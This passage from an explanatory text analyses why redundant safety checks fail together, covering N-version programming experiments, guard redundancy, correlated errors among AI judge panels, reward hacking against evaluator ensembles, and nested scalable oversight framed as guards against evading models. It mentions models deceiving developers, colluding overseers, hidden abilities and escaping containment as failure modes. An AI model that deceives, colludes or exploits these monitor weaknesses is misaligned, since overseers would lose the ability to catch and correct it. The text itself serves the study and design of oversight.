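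With redundant checks, extra numbers help. Suppose the company tries out the monitor and the approver on 1,000 dangerous changes, and each misses 100. If their misses are independent, the approver also misses a tenth of the monitor's 100, so 10 changes, or 1%, get past both. But a change that fools the monitor may be more likely than others to fool the approver. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two checks always fail together. Then

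P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the monitor's and approver's misses have a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both miss a bad change is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. Out of 1,000 bad changes, 46 get past both, and the approver catches only 54 of the monitor's 100 misses, instead of the 90 it would catch if the misses were independent.

Layers can fail together because they share a part. Suppose every layer relies on one program to describe a change, and all the layers fail when that program is wrong, which happens 2% of the time. The rest of the time, each layer independently fails 10% of the time. The chance that all k layers fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ᵏ, which is 11.8% for one layer, 2.98% for two and 2.10% for three. Adding more layers can't bring it below 2%. A company with two layers would gain more from halving the shared program's error rate, which lowers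 the chance of failure to 1.99%, than from adding a third layer, which lowers it to 2.10%.

Multiplying the failure rates of two separately tested layers gives their joint failure rate only if the layers fail independently. The engineer who sent the broker 300 forbidden requests had good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. If a second layer passed a similar test, multiplication would give a joint rate below one in 10,000. Showing that rate directly would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption of independence, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace them. At more ordinary failure rates, experimenters have tested the assumption and found it false.

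### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the versions run, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. The very high reliability expected of the method depended on the versions failing independently. By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using a two-version form in the Airbus A310's wing controls and in Swedish railway signals.

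Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

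Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight versions failed at once.

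Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Most of the programmers had little work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only one fairly small program, and that several versions might still be better than one. They found that reliability may be lower than it would be if the versions failed independently.

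They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes, and that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The bookkeeping company could produce the second effect by accident if it tuned both its monitor and its broker's rules on one list of past incidents. It would correct each one's failures on that list, but both would remain weak on whatever the list omits.

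### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee had put the idea of shared difficulty into mathematical form in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses dangerous change x. Two reviewers who never communicate both miss that change with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all changes,

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts the square of the average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one change to another. It can't be negative, so two such reviewers can do no better than independence predicts, and they match that prediction only if every change is equally hard.

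Suppose one dangerous change in five is hard, and a reviewer misses 48% of the hard ones but only 0.5% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall, and two reviewers both miss 0.2 × 0.48² + 0.8 × 0.005², or about 4.6%. A correlation of 0.4 gave the same figure, although these reviewers have no contact and share no software. A third reviewer of the same kind lowers the rate to 2.2%, whereas it would be 0.1% if their misses were independent.

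An attacker can make matters worse by submitting only hard changes, and both reviewers will miss 23% of them (0.48²). Two checks that share no weakness can also fail together if someone looks for a case that defeats both, which is why two unrelated omissions in Lean's checkers were dangerous. Average miss rates from ordinary work are a poor guide to either situation.

Under this model, a second check that is no better than the first can still add a great deal if it is good at different things, while a better one may add little if it tends to miss the same changes. Suppose the company replaces one of the two reviewers with a specialist tool that also misses 10% overall, but misses only 5% of the changes that people find hard and about 11% of those they find easy. The reviewer and the tool together miss only about 0.5%, which is half of what independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller extended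 Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover deliberately different methods like these.

Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee such a difference. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

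The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Programs from different companies and in different languages had this mistake, and they often failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their members shared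 a fault. Voting thus worked well against an individual program's mistakes but poorly against the mistake that the task encouraged.

### Guards who know about one another

Unlike programs, people may relax because another layer is also checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make a site less secure through common error, slackening or overconfidence.

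An added component can introduce a common error, a failure that brings down the other components too. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines, where he assumed that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight. The chance of losing all power is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. A second engine lowers the risk because it can take over if the first fails, but with more than two, the added risk of a failure that disables every engine outweighs the benefit. Boeing used a similar analysis when it decided to put two engines on its 777.

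A second layer can cause harm when it fails, like an engine that catches fire. A guard may secretly work for the attackers, or a security tool may expose the credentials it can access. Attackers apparently obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases through the project's own security scanner.

Slackening means that each person makes less effort because others are also on watch. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75% effective and every added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each added guard leaves the others with 85%, or alternatively 95%, of their previous effectiveness. If a site is safe whenever at least one guard succeeds, the three assumptions give these results:

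| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody had public data showing which column was closest to the truth. Bunn thought a collapse at six guards implausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that the guards stop working. He also explained how adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force could also work in pairs, which would limit what a single traitor could do. Still, Bunn agreed with Sagan that it is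 wrong to treat guards as independent components.

Sagan's example of overconfidence is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and the second was a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would make the first ring slow to seal. Four managers at the company that built the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and both failed. Other writers explain the decision by pressure to launch or by NASA's habit of accepting small departures from its standards, and these explanations are compatible with Sagan's. But the managers did worry less about the first ring because there was a second, even though the cold affected both.

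Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms at a guarded site. With common error, meaning that some guards worked for the attackers, adding guards made the site less secure. Slackening made this worse. Overconfidence didn't cause extra guards to reduce security, but it left the site more exposed to common error. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions about guards and don't show how real guards behave.

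At the bookkeeping company, an approver who works alone misses 10% of dangerous changes. The company adds a monitor that misses 30%. If the approver stays as careful as before and the misses are independent, only 3% get past both. But if the approver starts to rely on the monitor and misses half of the dangerous changes, 15% get past both, more than the approver missed alone. The company might also start letting the agent make riskier changes, as the shuttle managers did with the weather.

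*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. LiteLLM's engineers relaxed the approval rule for a similar reason, to release security fixes faster. Extra checks increase the temptation to turn them off, because their false alarms accumulate and interrupt work more often. If five checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, and do so independently, together they block nearly 10%.

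### When a second argument lowers confidence

Nuclear and railway regulators often require a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument may have two "legs", such as one based on tests and another on a mathematical proof, in the hope that one will hold if the other is weak. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined whether diversity could strengthen arguments as it was supposed to strengthen software.

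Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, analysed an idealised case with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements and the probabilities that connect them. In one plausible version, adding a second leg to the argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. With other numbers, adding a second leg that was entirely favourable left less confidence than the first leg alone. They took no position on how often this happens with real experts and systems.

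A simpler invented example shows how good news can lower confidence. The company tests its broker against a checklist of forbidden requests, and the broker passes. The owner is now 95% sure that the checklist is sound. If it is, the broker is 99% likely to be safe. If it is too vague to reveal faults, the broker is only 50% likely to be safe. The owner's overall confidence that the broker is safe is therefore 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 97%.

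An outside auditor then applies the same checklist and finds nothing to remark on. If the checklist is sound, auditors nearly always raise some minor point even about a safe broker, so the probability of a spotless report is only 5%. If the checklist is vague, the probability is 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the checklist is vague rises from 5% to about 46%, and confidence in the broker falls to about 77%. Confidence falls despite the favourable report because the company's own tests also depended on the checklist being sound.

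An auditor with a separately written checklist would have caused less trouble, because a clean report could then have revealed little about the company's checklist. The company can also ask its auditor to plant a few known faults in a copy of the broker. If using the checklist on the copy turns up those faults, a clean report on the real broker is much stronger evidence that the broker is sound.

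### What a later judge can see

The auditor at least examined the broker, but many layers examine only what an earlier layer has passed on. Suppose the agent writes that all tests passed, the monitor reads this and reports that the deployment looks safe, and the approver reads the monitor's report. Neither the monitor nor the approver has any evidence about the tests beyond the agent's statement.

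Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, state the limit as a lemma about a stack of judges who assess a model's answers. Write Obs₁ for what the first judge sees, Obs₂ for what the second sees, and so on. If each judge receives only what the previous one passes on, there is a function f for each step such that

Obsᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(Obsᵢ).

If two situations look the same to one judge, they look the same to every later judge. Later judges may see less than earlier ones, because summaries leave things out, but they can't see more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reached a similar conclusion about monitors that all read one record.

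Mason and Anand give the example of a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. A model might report the study's conclusion correctly, or it might invent the same sentence when no such study exists. A judge who sees only the sentence and lacks the resources to look up the study can't tell which has happened, and neither can a second judge who reads the first one's verdict. Mason and Anand conclude by induction that no finite stack of such judges solves the problem.

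The argument assumes that the judges can't look anything up or question the model again, and that the true answer and the invented one produce the same text. Mason and Anand exempt arrangements where a later judge goes back to the original material, or where the system also passes on evidence such as the documents it retrieved. The lemma therefore covers an approver who reads only the monitor's report, but not one who opens the code.

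It also doesn't show that a second judge of the same text is useless. The lemma limits what a judge could distinguish by perfect reasoning, and real judges reason much less well than that. If a column of figures in the agent's report has the wrong total, a careful second judge may catch the error by adding up the figures, even though a careless first judge passed the same text. A second judge may also know something the first didn't, such as that no Dr Yamamoto works in the field.

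Mason and Anand's measurements support this reply. They scored methods of recognising invented answers on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Answer length alone scored 0.63, and combinations of several text features scored up to 0.70, so the text contained usable evidence and some methods used it better than others. Asking the four models how confident they were was worse than guesswork, because they tended to report more confidence in their invented answers than in their correct ones.

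Another experiment gave a judge the model's uncertainty about each successive word, new evidence that a developer can record as the model writes. Across 200 questions and four small models, the judge chose 30% of the answers for verification, and the system withdrew any that turned out to be invented. Accuracy was 87.6% when the judge chose by length and 90.2% when it chose by uncertainty. The uncertainty measure failed on made-up references, which the models produced fluently. Looking those references up instead raised accuracy to 91.8%. These gains are modest, and all the methods depended on somebody checking the chosen answers against the facts.

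A second reader is useful when the first may have reasoned badly, but much less useful when both lack a fact they need. If the agent claims that all tests passed, the company will learn more by rerunning the tests than by having more people reread the claim.

### Seven ways to train an AI safely

The same questions apply to the methods developers use to make the models themselves safer. Many developers describe these methods as defence in depth, meaning several protections that back one another up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

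To see where real techniques might lie between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- **Cost:** safety takes more money or performance than developers will give up.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
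- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the people in charge.
- **Spreading:** training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere.
- **Judging:** assessing a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

They reasoned from the published literature about whether each condition threatens each technique. Their table gives the following results:

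| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | Capability, deception, spreading, judging, generalisation | None |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, spreading, judging, generalisation | None |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, spreading, judging, generalisation | None |
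| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spreading, judging, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Deception, generalisation | None |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalisation | None |

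The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so by this analysis, adding either of them to human feedback removes none of its weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only poor generalisation threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they knew of no highly capable general model that anyone had trained with debate. Some techniques may be impossible to combine because they require building the model in different ways.

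The table shows whether a technique has a weakness, but not how likely that weakness is to matter. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail at very different levels of it, so the more robust one could still protect against the other's failures. The conditions may also occur together, since a model that deceives its developers may be more inclined to collude. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the table's entries are debatable even by their own reasoning. The table lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but their discussion says that the AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both.

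They also left out monitoring and other protections that work after training. These could complement the techniques in the table because they don't depend on the training having worked. A sandbox, for instance, limits a model in the same way whether it generalises well or badly.

### Four questions about a proposed layer

Suppose someone at the bookkeeping company proposes a second AI monitor, from the same supplier as the first, that reads the first one's reports. Someone else proposes a program that rebuilds each new version on a clean machine, reruns the tests and compares the result with the version awaiting deployment. The company can ask four questions about each proposal.

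| Question | Second AI monitor | Program that reruns the tests |
|---|---|---|
| What new evidence does it see? | None | The test results themselves |
| Which failures does it share with existing layers? | Whatever the first monitor left out, and probably the supplier's blind spots | Gaps in the tests |
| What does it add to the trusted computing base? | Nothing for the approval rule, if it can only refuse | Nothing for the approval rule, if it can only refuse and holds no keys |
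| What might people stop doing because it exists? | Reading a change that two monitors have passed | Asking whether the tests cover the change |

The program is the better choice. The second monitor might still catch some faulty reasoning, and it would be more useful if it read the agent's commands directly and came from a different developer. How much more useful depends on how often different AI models make the same mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

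The company can also measure how much its own layers' misses overlap. If it sends 200 harmless imitations of dangerous changes past both the monitor and the approver, and each misses 10%, about two should get past both if their misses are independent. If nine do, the correlation between their misses is probably closer to 0.4. The imitations need to include changes that are hard to spot, since both layers are likely to miss those.

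Repeating the trial a few months after adding a layer shows whether people have begun to rely on it. If the approver now misses more problems, the company can hide the monitor's verdict until the approver has decided. The approver then has to read the change, and the monitor can still block it.

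## AI models as overseers: panels and chains

Instead of relying on a single AI monitor, the bookkeeping company could have a panel of models from several suppliers vote on each deployment. Or it could build a chain, in which a weaker model that it already trusts oversees a stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Both ideas are attractive because models are faster and cost less than people who can review an agent's work. But the panel's members need to make different mistakes, and the chain's first model needs to merit the company's trust.

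### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, so Kohli could take the majority label as the right answer.

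On the first dataset, the average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average error of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

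For this panel, n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.18. The nine judges therefore steadied the average about as much as two independent judges would have. A panel of eighteen similar judges would have about 2.35 effective votes, and adding more could never raise that figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
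|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Competing explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column shows results for a simulated panel in which each judge kept its own error rates on both easy and hard items but voted independently. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 8 to 22 percentage points. It also did worse than its best member on two datasets, although identifying the best member requires knowing the right answers.

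More complex ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the score on the first dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's error patterns from its agreement with the others lowered the score to 70.7%. Across all the tests, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

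The panel was still more reliable when its judges agreed. On the first dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 91% of those answers were right. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, so a company could sensibly send disagreements to a person. But the unanimous answers were still wrong on one item in eleven, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had been independent.

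Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as right was simply the one most people chose. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, treating the people as interchangeable.

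### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

The pattern extends well beyond nine models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350, mostly through public records of their answers to multiple-choice questions. In the records of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of records, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a panel of monitors would also be drawn to those tempting answers.

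One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A company that buys models from two suppliers might be getting two nearly identical ones. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The researchers don't know why, but they found that harder questions explained little of the trend.

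Their other main result is that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A judge will naturally accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

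*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake for the company to choose its second monitor for being different from the first. The researchers had pairs of models judge true and false statements and measured how often both accepted a false one. The correlation formula for two checks splits that rate into a part that independent errors would produce and a part due to correlation, so they could see which part changed.

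They first compared the models' answers with the output of *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a statement as true. With probes, both members of a pair accepted a false statement 9.1% of the time, down from 13.3%. The probes' greater accuracy cut the independent part from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the correlated part fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the supplier's name was a poor guide to how often two models would accept the same false statement.

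The same arithmetic applies to the bookkeeping company. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 4.6% of those changes. Suppose the company replaces one with a monitor that lowers the correlation to 0.26 but misses 20%. The new pair is more diverse but slightly worse, because both monitors now miss 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 5.1%, of dangerous changes.

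### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements required known right answers, which a company often lacks in daily use. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute, which is to ask each model about a statement and its opposite. A model that accepts both "version 212 changes the tax calculation" and "version 212 leaves the tax calculation alone" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false.

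The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If they also both accept the true statement in six of the ten, the company can detect those six. In the other four, at least one model has accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, and the company can't distinguish its answers from those of a model that is right. Models trained to be consistent will make more of these undetectable errors, so the test is least informative about them, even though companies would prefer to use them as monitors.

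Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all judges can't be detected from their scores alone. Say three judges give a deployment 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. It may deserve an 8, with the third judge a point too generous, or a 3, with all three sharing an error of five points. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. The company needs an outside reference, such as the result of running the code. If the reference is another AI judge, that judge's mistakes will look like errors shared by the whole panel, though two references with unrelated mistakes can correct for this.

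Errors that judges share do more harm when an agent produces many candidates and submits the one that scores best, because a high score may reflect the judges' error more than the candidate's quality. Afrin and Shihab show that, with K candidates, the best score overstates quality by an average of at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's average error, leaving aside any constant bias and assuming that large errors are suitably rare. This limit is 2.1 standard deviations for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand. Adding judges reduces the standard deviation, but not below the level set by the error they all share.

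### From labelled sentences to monitoring an agent

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification, in which a model receives a short, complete item and picks one of a few answers. The company's monitor reads a long series of actions, and the danger may lie in how they combine. The monitor may also lack a fact it needs, which it may be able to get by rerunning a test. Dangerous actions are also rare, so an average over all items can hide how a panel performs on them. In Kohli's first dataset, the panel had 2.40 effective votes on neutral sentence pairs but 1.85 on contradictions.

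Monitors may be more or less alike than these judges. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model reviews another's work than when both judge a fixed statement. The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, using coding agents, found common faults across suppliers, but those agents were writing programs, not reviewing them. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, at equal safety, requiring approval from two independent sources of evidence blocked fewer correct payments than counting votes.

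### The arithmetic of a chain

Members of a panel are usually about as capable as one another. Nested oversight is meant for the case where the system to be overseen is stronger than anything the company trusts. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often it would work. They treat each step as a game between a guard and a stronger model that tries to get past it, here called the evader. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players use. If the guard's score is G and the evader's is H, the guard wins with probability

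p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two equally rated players each win half their games. A guard rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of games, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%.

Engels and colleagues give each model a general score for overall ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers, and separate scores for guarding and evading in each game. They assume that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability, except that very weak models can't play at all and very strong ones may have no room to improve. The slope of the line is the number of points of game skill gained for each point of general ability.

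The chain succeeds only if every guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Adding a step makes each guard's task easier but creates another point where the chain can fail.

For example, let both slopes be 1, and let the first guard have a general score of 1,000 and the final model one of 1,400. Suppose the first guard is exactly as good at guarding as the final model is at evading. With a single step, the guard wins half the time. Now suppose the company inserts a model with a general score of 1,200 between them. This model is 200 points worse at evading than the final model, so the first guard beats it 76% of the time. It is also 200 points better at guarding than the first guard, so it beats the final model 76% of the time. Both guards win with probability 0.76², or about 57.7%.

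| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Two steps are best here, but the gain is modest and depends on a generous assumption. The first guard is assumed to match a model 400 points more capable, which means the game heavily favours guards. If models were equally good at guarding and evading, the single guard would win 9.1% of the time and a two-step chain only 5.8%. With these slopes, nesting helps only if guarding is easier than evading for models of equal ability.

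### Four games from 2025

Engels and colleagues measured the scores in four games. In one, a judge reads a debate and decides which side is right. Another is the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In the third the guard inspects programs for hidden misbehaviour, and in the fourth it tries to keep an AI contained in a simulated company. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they calculated these chances of success:

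| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Inspecting programs | 10.0% |
| Simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The trends as models become more capable are more encouraging than the overall results. In debate and the simulated company, more capable guards did better, while more capable evaders gained little. But in the inspection game, evaders gained more from general ability than guards did.

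These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models involved. The evaders were following instructions to play a part, and nobody had trained them for it. Engels and colleagues also measured the success rate of single steps and multiplied the rates, which assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Although coinciding failures harm a panel, they can help a chain. In the two-step example, the chain would succeed 76% of the time if the two guards always failed together. But a flaw that slips through the first step could make the second guard worse at its job, and multiplying the rates leaves out that effect on later rounds.

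Even a far better chain would need to keep working over many rounds. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing, and one failure loses control for good, the chance of still having control drops below half after 69 rounds.

### What makes the first model trusted

The calculation starts from a first guard that nothing else in the chain checks. It is the chain's root of trust, and the company might accept it because it is weak, because it did well in tests, or because of how its developer trained it.

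Trust based on weakness rests on the claim that the model can't do something, such as plan a deception. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that observing a model's behaviour can't establish this without assuming that the model cooperates. In his example, a judge marks worked solutions by looking only at the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. One model reads the reasoning and another doesn't. If the first chooses to respond as though it hadn't, the judge sees identical behaviour from both.

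A model's small size also gives some reason to doubt that it can do difficult things. Mahran discusses experiments in which researchers recovered hidden abilities by retraining a model on a few good examples. His result is about observing an unchanged model, so it doesn't rule out recovery by retraining, but failing to recover an ability still wouldn't prove that the model lacked it. A model too weak to deceive anyone may also be too weak to notice deception, since guards in the games of Engels and colleagues generally improved with general ability.

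Test results, such as the number of planted faults an overseer model found, can support the claim that it catches faults of that kind. But that number depends on the grader. Other AI models may score the overseer too highly if it shares their mistakes. The same bias is a reason for caution about choosing a first overseer that closely resembles the model it will oversee.

A developer knows which data it used to train a model and can keep to a method that has worked before. Relying on this training history still requires complete records and an understanding of how that kind of training affects behaviour in situations it didn't include. A trait can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. Customers can seldom examine any of this and mostly have to take the developer's word.

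A model with all three kinds of support is a better first guard than a model with only one, if the evidence for each kind is independent. The company can also rely less on the first guard by giving it only the power to refuse, so that a mistake about its trustworthiness disables only that layer.

### The argument from undecidability

Two papers from 2026 argue that no improvement in the first model or the links can make such a chain conclusive. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers an AI that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself freely. The part about chains goes as follows:

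1. Whether a program is safe depends on what it does with every possible input, and some programs are safe while others are not.
2. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a property of this kind.
3. For programs that change themselves in ways that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next change will alter the program's safety.
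4. A supervisor able to check a fully general AI must itself be a fully general AI.
5. Every supervisor in a chain therefore raises the same problem as the AI below it, and the last one has no supervisor.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no chain, however long, can provide an algorithmic guarantee that the first AI will stay safe.

The second premise is Rice's theorem, from 1953. To see why it holds, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever deploy untested code. An engineer could write a program that runs any chosen calculation to the end without deploying anything, then deploys untested code. This program is dangerous if and only if the calculation ends. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The third premise applies the same theorem to whether a program keeps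 its safety status after its next change.

Both of those premises are sound, but they concern methods that must work for every program. They don't show that any particular program is beyond verification. Rice's theorem didn't prevent the developers of seL4 from proving their kernel correct, because they had designed it to make a proof feasible. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. He also accepts that his theorem about self-modification may not apply to a system that can change itself only in a few permitted ways. He considers this restriction a sacrifice of generality, but it would matter little to the bookkeeping company, which doesn't need an agent that can rewrite itself without limit.

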